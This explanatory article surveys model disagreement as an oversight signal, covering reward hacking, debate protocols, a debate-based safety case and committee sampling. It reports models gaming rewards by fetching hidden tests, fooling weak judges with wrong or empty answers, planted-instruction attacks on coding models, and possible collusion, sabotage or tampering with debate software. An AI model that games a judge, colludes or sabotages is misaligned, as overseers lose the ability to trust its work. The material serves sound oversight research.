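# Disagreement between AI models as a signal for training and oversight

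## What disagreement between models can reveal

Two AI models disagree when they give incompatible answers to the same question or incompatible verdicts on the same work. If the question has one right answer, at least one of the models is wrong, and an observer can know this without knowing the answer. Researchers use such disagreements to find errors and to produce a training signal for other models. Most of the models involved are large language models, which generate text and, increasingly, computer code and actions. Researchers are interested in this indirect sign of error because of the way developers train these models.

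### Training on a reward

A language model first learns to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this early stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida and, some lines later, a convention on plant varieties. To turn such a model into one that answers questions, developers show it examples of good answers and then train it on a reward, a number that rates each of its answers.

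In this second stage, reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly writes several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then scores everything the first model writes so that, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, people don't have to judge every output. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a model whose judgement supplies the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can often score answers with a program that compares the final answer with a stored one or runs a set of tests.

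All these scores are stand-ins for what developers want from an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for what developers want and r̃ for the score the answer gets. Training can only raise r̃. The two tend to rise together early on, but with enough optimization pressure the model reaches unusual outputs that the scorer handles badly, and r̃ can keep climbing while r* falls. Raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking.

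According to NIST, the US standards institute, developers began to encounter the problem as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of its training episodes on a large family of coding tasks, for instance by getting hold of hidden tests or a reference solution. For earlier Claude models, the rate was 0.12% to 0.44%. Attempts to cheat were far more common, occurring in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model in a comparison on shared tasks. Anthropic also found that around half of the training environments where the model had to operate a computer through its screen either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it.

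### When the judge is weaker than the model

RLAIF can lead to the same failure in another way. The reward is the opinion of a judge, meaning the human or model that decides whether an answer is correct or which side of an exchange is right, and the judge is often weaker than the model it scores, sometimes because a weaker judge costs less. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses the small GPT-5-mini to supply the training reward for efficiency, and uses the larger GPT-5 only for parts of the score that measures true performance.

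Even if computing were cheaper, whoever trains the strongest model so far would have no stronger model to judge it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think developers could end up using the previous generation to judge the next, and they imitated that in an experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using verdicts from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. When the model trained alone, with no opponent to point out its mistakes, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The researchers could see this only because they had correct answers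 that they kept out of the training.

This kind of reward hacking, which exploits the judge's errors, is called judge hacking. It can be cruder than a plausible but wrong proof. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models that learned to submit nearly empty answers, which their judges marked as correct.

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervisor may therefore lack time or ability, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds both problems with models that act on their own, because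 they work faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. There has been progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence on these methods comes almost entirely from experiments.

Disagreement between models is an appealing signal for oversight because noticing it takes less skill than resolving it. A supervisor who can't follow either of two long derivations can still see that one ends in 12 and the other in 15.

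### Opponents, independent models and attackers

A supervisor can find disagreements between models by having them argue against each other, having them answer separately, or training one to make another fail. The disagreements these methods produce differ considerably.

In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, and each earns reward for winning. In one version, a model proposes a solution and a critic attacks it. Kenton and colleagues used a single model for both roles, under different instructions, and the critic's reward rose as the judge's support for the solution fell. This set-up gives the critic a reason to object to correct solutions as well as wrong ones, so an objection alone gives the supervisor almost no information about whether the solution is correct. The judge's verdict after hearing the argument is more useful, but its quality is limited by how well the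 judge evaluates arguments.

Models in an ensemble answer the same question separately and are not rewarded for disagreeing, so when they do disagree, the supervisor has a reason to check the item. The disagreement does not show which model is right. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, showed that disagreement can be measured without generating a second answer. A second model reads the first model's answer in one pass, and the answer is flagged if the second model assigns it low probability or is uncertain in its predictions as it reads. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, this method identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

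An attacker is a model that learns to find inputs on which another model fails. Each success produces an input paired with a bad response. Developers can use these pairs in the next round of training, which is called adversarial training, or keep them for testing. In one test reported by Anthropic, the security company Gray Swan trained an attacker to plant instructions in material that Claude models read during coding work, and a stronger version of the attacker succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. Somebody still has to recognise the failures. That is easy if a program can check whether the model obeyed a planted instruction. If the failure is a subtle mistake in a legal argument, the supervisor still has the original problem of judging work that is hard to check.

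### Why disagreement proves more than agreement

Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each with exactly one right answer, and differ on 15. On each of those 15 at most one model can be right, so their 200 answers contain at least 15 errors. A little more follows. Fifteen errors cannot fall on two models without one of them having eight or more, so at least one model scores 92% or lower. If a user had required 95% from both, which allows ten errors in all, at least one model has missed the requirement, and nobody has looked at an answer key. (Which one missed it, the comparison cannot settle.)

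The models agree on the other 85 questions, but that doesn't show how many they got right. They may both be right on all of them, or both wrong on all of them because they made the same mistake each time. Two identical copies of a model that always gave the same answer would agree on all 100 questions, however many they got wrong.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build an alarm. The method goes through every possible count of how often each answer is correct and works out what scores the graders could have had. One worked example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers, which graders had to mark as a win for A, a win for B, or a tie. The benchmark's authors, voting together, gave 5 wins to A, 10 wins to B and 10 ties, while GPT-4 gave 4, 18 and 3. Under each of the 351 possible counts, at least one grader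 must score below roughly 46% on at least one of the three marks. An alarm set at 50% would therefore have gone off with no knowledge of the right answers. The method gives only an upper limit on the lowest score, and the actual score can be much lower, as it was for GPT-4, whose accuracy on ties was about 14%.

Agreement can still be evidence, but only with an assumption about how the models fail. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. In their example, one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the worse model also makes every mistake the better one makes, both accept 5%, so ten times as many errors produce no disagreement even though each model's accuracy is unchanged.

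Disagreement between models shows that at least one of them is wrong only if the question has a right answer. Models may also differ because the question has no settled answer or because the instructions are vague. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found especially weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity, and it would be rash to assume that every one of those conflicts involves a mistake.

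### What averaging and voting discard

People usually combine conflicting judgements into one, because training needs a single number and users want a single answer. Kenton and colleagues had their judge vote eight times on each solution and used the average as the reward, so six votes in favour gave a reward of 0.75. Those votes all came from one model, so their spread reflects that model's own inconsistency. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) takes the mean of scores from three different judges and reports that this mean ranks outputs much as human raters do. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) uses the majority label of three judges. In multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and revise them, with no judge and no reward for winning, usually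 in the hope that they will settle on one answer.

Averaging the judges' scores cancels mistakes that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges share. Gorbett and colleagues cite Afrin and Shihab (2026) for the claim that nobody can detect a shared mistake from the scores alone.

Averaging and voting hide the pattern of the conflict. Scores of 9, 9 and 3 average to 7, and so do three scores of 7. A two-to-one vote yields the same label as a unanimous one. In the example of the 100 questions, a consensus procedure would turn the 15 conflicts into agreed answers, and a reviewer could no longer tell them from the other 85 unless somebody had kept the original answers. Keeping them is easy, and the case against averaging is much weaker when they are kept alongside the average.

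The rate of agreement alone is a poor substitute for that record. If two judges each label 95% of items "safe" at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* found that agreement was inflated in this way where one label dominated. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *A Contradiction Judge*, pairs of judges gave the same label to 95% or 96% of items, and kappa was between 0.75 and 0.79. Those values are usually read as substantial agreement, but the paper warns that they show the judges are reliable, not that they are right.

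### Where the positions part

People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what to do when models conflict, and about whether to make them conflict on purpose.

Debate works only if judges end up closer to the truth after hearing both sides, and an eloquent case for a wrong answer might just as easily mislead them. Even if judges do improve, running two models and a judge takes more computation than running one model. Using the same computation to have one model answer many times and taking the majority answer might improve accuracy as much. A signal that identifies errors now may also stop doing so once training rewards models for influencing it, as happened with the lone judge in the Google DeepMind experiment.

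The value of comparing independent models depends on their error correlation, which is how much more often they get the same questions wrong than their error rates alone would predict. If it is high, a second model's answer adds little. The hardest flaw to detect may be one that somebody has planted deliberately. Researchers study such flaws with exercises in which a red team hides a flaw and a blue team looks for it, but it is still unclear how often the blue team succeeds when the red team knows that someone will be looking.

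## The case for debate before a judge

A person who cannot follow a long argument may still be able to check one line of it. OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed training two models by having them debate before a human judge. OpenAI compared the arrangement to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. Much of the theory since then has come from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that Irving later joined.

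### The game

Both models see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so if the winner earns 1, the loser earns −1. Each model may give any answer, including the same one as its opponent. The hope is that after enough training both will give the true answer because it is the easiest one to defend. Once training is over, a developer can drop the debate and ask the model for its answer.

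The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The side with a false answer has to defend every part of its case, while the other side only has to refute one. They want the judge to rule against a side if any part of its case is refuted. In human competitive debate, by contrast, a debater loses points for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered.

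"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and doesn't cover Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If the first model switched from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, it should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient counter to Alaska.

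A single line of argument can settle the question only if both sides play optimally, meaning each always makes the move that gives it the best chance against the strongest possible replies. A side with a better line would have taken it, so the line the judge sees is evidence about all the lines the debaters left out. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about two Go professionals by watching one game and counting the score at the end.

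The inference also requires opponents of about equal strength, because a much stronger model could defend falsehoods that the weaker one can't refute. Self-play meets this requirement by having copies of one model play both sides. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each copy read the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

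### Finding one wrong step among 1,024

Suppose two models add up a ledger of 1,024 entries for a judge who has time to do one addition. One model gets 51,200. The other gets 51,300 because it misread entry 700 as 150 instead of 50.

The judge first asks both models for the running balance after entry 512. They give the same figure, so their calculations must diverge in the second half. The judge then asks for the balance after entry 768. The figures differ, so the error lies between entries 513 and 768. Each round halves the disputed range, and after ten rounds the models agree on the balance after entry 699 and disagree on the balance after entry 700. The judge reads entry 700, adds it to the agreed balance and knows which model is wrong.

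The model with the wrong total can't hide its error by giving false balances along the way. If it gives a false balance at entry 512, the first half contains an error that the debate can find, and if it gives the true balance, the error must be in the second half. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round, so a ledger with a million entries takes twenty rounds.

Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to a much larger problem, counting the prime numbers up to an enormous limit. The judge only has to add, subtract and test a single number for primality. In both cases, though, the honest model has to know the correct figure at every midpoint. This takes only 1,024 additions for the ledger, but for a count of primes up to a number hundreds of digits long, it takes a calculation that no real computer could finish.

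### One adviser or two

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, even though it may have been hard to fill in.

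Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H. A judge who answers question q alone computes H(q) and can handle problems in P. If one adviser supplies evidence x, the judge computes H(q, x) and can handle problems in NP. If a second adviser can attack that evidence with a reply y, the answer is yes when some x survives every possible y, written ∃x∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves is in PSPACE. NP lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe NP is much smaller, though nobody has proved it.

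So in theory, a second, opposing adviser helps a great deal without making the judge any cleverer. But this result depends on strong assumptions. The judge has to be an algorithm that never makes a mistake, whereas people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The debaters must have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but training might not find it or keep it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a model that has gone back to lying.

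Randomness is another difficulty. If each step of a simulation includes some noise, a dishonest model can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely, and checking one step would not reveal the problem.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) calls the comparison an analogy and leaves the question of human judges to experiments. It reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time without that rule.

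### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little human time debate needs in principle. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single zeros or ones) that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

A calculation might have 1,024 elementary operations, each taking two bits and producing one. One model, the proposer, writes down the result of every operation. The other model, the critic, names one operation whose stated result doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes 10 bits because there are 1,024 to choose from. The judge reads the name, the stated result and the two inputs, for a total of 13 bits. For a calculation of s operations, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, so a billion operations need about 33 bits. There isn't much room to do better, because the judge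 must read at least log₂(n) bits to check any function that depends on all n bits of its input.

The main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of help that depends only on the length of the question. The judge therefore needs to read only that many bits for any problem that debate can settle efficiently. But the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so the critic always finds a bad operation if there is one.

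### Errors that neither side can find

Real debaters can't always do that. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They had fixed several weaknesses in the rules. To deal with ambiguous statements, for example, they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. (With debaters that have unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.) But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest side could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, but that neither could locate.

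Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers without revealing them. The dishonest side picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest side knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say reliably which one, it would have to be able to factor the number, and a common form of encryption is secure only if that is infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. They found nothing similar that the honest side could point out in the physics arguments.

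They also describe how to build these arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false but plausible claims from which almost anything follows.

To a judge, an argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden error looks almost the same as a sound one. A critic who checks a random step of the flawed argument will find it correct 999 times out of 1,000, compared with every time for the sound one. An honest debater can't avoid the problem by keeping its own case short. Two honest arguments about physics had grown to around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom of the argument for the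 honest side to win.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may use randomness and may occasionally err. A single adviser who gives the judge a complete written argument can already establish those conclusions. On this analysis, when the debaters are realistic, adding a second adviser does little to expand what the judge can trust.

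### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes one way for debate to work within this limit. The models set out all of their reasoning in steps that a person could judge, so that a dispute comes down to a single step, which a human rules on. If solving the problem takes T steps of work, the honest side needs work proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. For a model that drafts legal contracts, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. The guarantee also covers human judgements that vary at random.

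The paper contains an argument for using two models even here. Theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted adviser can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Those proofs rely on a precise mathematical description of the task, but developers have no such description of human judgement. They can only ask a person a question and record the verdict. When the checker depends on such a black box, the classic theorems are false, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two advisers compete.

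The drawback of debate is that models must write out their arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning that is short for a model can become infeasibly long when spelled out in steps a person can judge. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

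*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting a claim into parts but gives the critic an easier job. The proposer, here called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic, here called the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to identify a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, which the prover splits in turn, and a human judges the final claim.

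The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it has named the direction of the error correctly. Nobody knows the truth before the last round, so the protocol compares each estimate with the estimator's own estimates one level down and counts an inconsistency as an error.

Suppose the prover offers 100 subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. Under the older rules, the critic has to choose one and will be wrong 99 times out of 100. The estimator can say that one of the 100 is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is off by one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. If the prover hides the error again one level down, the estimate there is off by a hundredth of a percentage point.

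A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. If a true conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, the estimator can lower each subclaim's probability by one percentage point and declare the conclusion false. The prover gains little by exposing any one of these errors because each is so small. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, so a small ρ means the argument is robust.

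When all 100 subclaims are essential, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the claim is that most studies show a drug to be effective, and 60 out of 90 do. Fifteen of the 60 would have to be wrong for there to be no majority. If those 15 are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being among them, so ρ is 4.

For stable arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins against any estimator. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so when the estimator contradicts itself or the human judge, the prover wins back more than it lost earlier. They also prove that some estimator holds any dishonest prover to a low average reward, whether or not the argument is stable. An honest prover with a correct but fragile argument loses. They regard this as the safe way to fail, and suggest that mathematical claims, which tend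 to be fragile, could go to a computer proof checker instead.

The guarantee has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any single question may be wrong. The estimator's strategy has to fit the prover it faces, so the authors recommend several training updates to the estimator for each one to the prover. The bound on the estimator's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, and the drug example, with its 90 studies, would be infeasible on that bound. The main theorem also needed a correction. In a July 2026 revision, the authors report that an earlier version defined stability wrongly and that three of them found and fixed the error.

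### Sensitive arguments

Those three also co-wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later, simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then works out ρ, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each one, and the debate continues there.

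The critic does not need to know which subclaim is false. If the proposer says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when no majority does, then at least a quarter of the papers counted as supportive must be misdescribed. Checking one of those papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. If the proposer instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, the critic wins by pointing out that a single error would overturn the majority.

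With d levels of splitting, each debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 293 independent debates bring the chance of catching the false claim to 99%. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ (970,299) claims at the bottom level. Li and colleagues also improve on the earlier guarantee. Theirs covers each individual question, and honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each side whatever the other does.

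The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use substantially fewer than ρ^d queries to that judgement, including the critic's. The ledger example meets this limit exactly. Each disputed stretch splits into two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2, and there are ten levels, so d is 10. That gives 2^10, or 1,024, which is the number of additions the honest model had to do before the debate, so halving the dispute reduced the judge's work but not the critic's.

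This narrows the 2018 claim considerably. When an argument depends on every one of its steps and the critic can't check them all, a lie is not harder to defend than to expose. Getting around this limit would require treating human judgement as more than a black box, and Li and colleagues think the best-known method, which amounts to reading the judge's code, is implausible for people. They also point to a July 2026 paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi that gets this kind of guarantee without a competing model, both for computations that still come out right when a small share of the judgements are wrong and for judgements with a special algebraic structure.

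### What must hold besides a good game

Even a perfect protocol would be only part of the reason to trust a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need. The system in the sketch is a somewhat superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is sabotage, for example through faked results.

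The sketch rests on four claims, each of which needs further support: training has brought the models close to the best possible play, models that play this well rarely give wrong answers, their error rate stays low once they are in use, and the setting can tolerate that rate.

| What must hold | How it could fail | What the sketch offers |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached the best play for both sides | The models never try certain good arguments, so training never rewards them | Early ideas, and an admission that this is a major gap |
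| The best play is honest | An obfuscated argument wins | A proof about the protocol |
| Judges make no large systematic errors | Human bias, or a judge model that misreports what people would decide | Trial debates on questions with known answers, and tests of the judge model's ability to deceive |
| Arguments are stable | Small errors in the parts change the conclusion | No evidence yet, though the protocol should return no answer in such cases |
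| Behaviour stays the same in use | New kinds of task, or a model that only pretended to be honest in training | Debate and training continue during use |
| A few errors cannot do serious harm | Errors add up to a coordinated plan | An isolated data centre, regular resets and repeated debates about the final paper |

Some of the difficulties have little to do with how well the models debate. Human judges see only the claims at the bottom of the argument, so a false conclusion might win if a word changes meaning between subclaims. A true conclusion might also lose because an expert knows it from long experience but can't explain it step by step. Buhl and colleagues think this second problem may be common in AI research, where a lot depends on a sense of which projects are promising.

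The last row of the table depends on the expected number of bad actions, which is 10 if the model takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad. The setting is safe if effective sabotage would take many more than that. Because the developers can't tell which errors the judge misses, the sketch assumes that each one does as much damage as possible. It also assumes that the model can't carry a plan over from one reset to the next, though it acknowledges that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. If a single bad action could be catastrophic, this part of the argument fails.

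They themselves judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* makes a more basic criticism of this kind of work. Safety cases for AI alignment have mostly tried to justify a finished system at release, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Collusion between the debaters

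Debate relies on each model having an incentive to expose the other's errors. A zero-sum reward provides this incentive because one model can gain only what the other loses, so the two cannot both gain by colluding. If both defend the same false answer, either one can earn a higher reward by showing the judge what is wrong with it.

Less competitive rules remove each model's incentive to expose the other's errors. A designer who is uneasy about training models to be persuasive might reward both debaters whenever both seem honest. Irving and colleagues considered this and rejected it because the judge has no independent test of honesty. Two models could agree on a consistent false story and both receive the full reward, so neither would have a reason to expose it. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* makes the same point about other well-meant changes. For instance, if both sides lose reward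 when a debate ends inconclusively, a model that spots a subtle flaw may do better to keep quiet than to risk confusing the judge.

Zero-sum rules don't guarantee that the debaters will compete, because a sufficiently capable model might break into the software that runs the debate and arrange for both sides to win every time. The judge is another weak point. Human time is scarce, so in the safety-case sketch a model that imitates human judges decides most debates, and that model might deliberately favour the system in training.

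The hardest problem to detect may be both debaters holding back the same argument. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. If two copies of a model avoid the same counterargument, their rewards stay balanced and the transcripts look like honest agreement. One test that Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding anything back. But the result would be the same if the other debater kept avoiding the same counterargument, so the strength of the evidence depends on how thoroughly that debater searches for arguments.

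## The case for comparing independent models

Debate rewards each model for finding the other's mistakes, but someone has to train the debaters, and a judge has to follow at least part of what they write. Comparing two models that answer the same question separately requires neither. If the models' mistakes fall partly on different questions, errors are more common where their answers differ, so a supervisor with limited time should check those questions first.

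### Asking for labels where a committee splits

The idea is older than language models. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's *Query by Committee* (1992) deals with a learner that must choose which examples to have labelled because each label is expensive.

Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a component starts to fail. The component has survived at 40 degrees and failed at 60, so any threshold between 40 and 60 fits the results. A test at 20 degrees would add no information, because all of those thresholds predict that the component survives. At 59 degrees, 95% of them predict failure, so the likely result rules out only the other 5%. At 50 degrees they split evenly, so either result eliminates half of them.

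If all the remaining thresholds are equally likely and a share p of them predicts failure, the test yields on average this many bits of information:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is 0 at 20 degrees, 0.29 at 59 and 1 at 50, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. Labels are most informative where the candidates split evenly, because the existing data constrains the answer least there.

In most learning problems, nobody can list every rule that fits the data. Seung and colleagues therefore train a committee of models on the same labels, each picked at random from the rules that fit. They then ask for the label of an input that splits the committee evenly. Even a committee of two helps a lot. For the engineer, a temperature chosen at random from the whole range yields 0.14 bits on average, because four out of five temperatures lie outside the disputed interval, and the average falls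 as the interval narrows. A random temperature on which two committee members disagree yields 0.84 bits on average, however narrow the interval has become.

With random examples, the error in this problem falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many. When a committee chooses the examples, the error falls exponentially, and the same cut takes only a fixed number of extra labels. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that this holds for a two-member committee whenever the information per label stays above some minimum. The committee reduces only the number of labels needed. As its members improve, they disagree less often, so the learner has to search through more and more unlabelled inputs to find the next one to label.

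Freund and colleagues also show that information gain alone is a poor guide to choosing tests. If the engineer has two components with separate thresholds, they could run evenly split tests on only the first component, gain a full bit each time, and learn nothing about the second. The committee avoids this problem because it picks from inputs that arrive at random, which include both components.

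Their algorithm stops once the two members have agreed on enough inputs in a row. After ten labels, it needs about 900 consecutive agreements to reach an error of at most 1% with 95% reliability. Agreement is good evidence here only because of demanding assumptions: the right rule is among the candidates, every label is correct, and the members are random draws from all the rules that fit the labels. We can't make any of these assumptions about two commercial language models.

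Neural networks made committees easy to produce. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles, groups of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. Large language models are usually too expensive to train several times, so recent work tends to compare existing models or run one model several times with different access to the material.

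### Sending disputed items to people

Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) took the second route in *EviSearch*. Their system fills in a table of 133 facts about each published trial of treatments for a type of prostate cancer. One agent reads the whole publication, including images of the pages, while another searches the text for relevant pages. Both run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. A third agent settles on a value, and a verifier looks for that value on the cited page. People then review the cells where the first two agents disagreed or the verifier couldn't reproduce the value.

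That queue held 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors. About 27% of the queued cells contained an error, compared with roughly 7% or 8% of the others. Correcting every error in the queue would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random would raise it to 93.0%. A fairer baseline is the search agent alone, which was slightly more accurate than the combined system and would reach 93.5% with random review. Compared with that baseline, the disagreement signal would add about 1.75 percentage points.

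*ReviewMap* (2026) reports a stronger signal on a simpler task, sorting 470 peer-review comments into three categories. A panel of models split on 69 of the comments, and those contained 30 of the panel's 47 mismatches with the human labels. The mismatch rate was 43% where the models split and about 4% where they all agreed.

How well agreement between models predicts a correct answer depends on how hard the question is and how strictly one compares answers. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extract 22 facts from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. When all four gave the same answer, it exactly matched the experts' answer 85.8% of the time. This fell to 52.7% when three agreed, and to 29.6% when only two agreed and the other two each gave a different answer.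 Much of this drop came from differences in wording. Once the researchers accepted answers with the same meaning, the figures were 95.3%, 72.7% and 72.0%, so agreement among three models was hardly a better sign than agreement between two. On the seven facts that took the most interpretation, unanimous answers were rare and exactly matched the experts' in only 8 of 21 cases.

Researchers can also use models to check labels that people have already written. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in a test that asks which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. They flagged 363 of the 4,917 items because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items without knowing which sense was the existing label or which one the models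 had chosen. The review changed 211 labels, kept 96, and removed the other 56 items from the test, 29 of them because each lexicographer chose a different sense.

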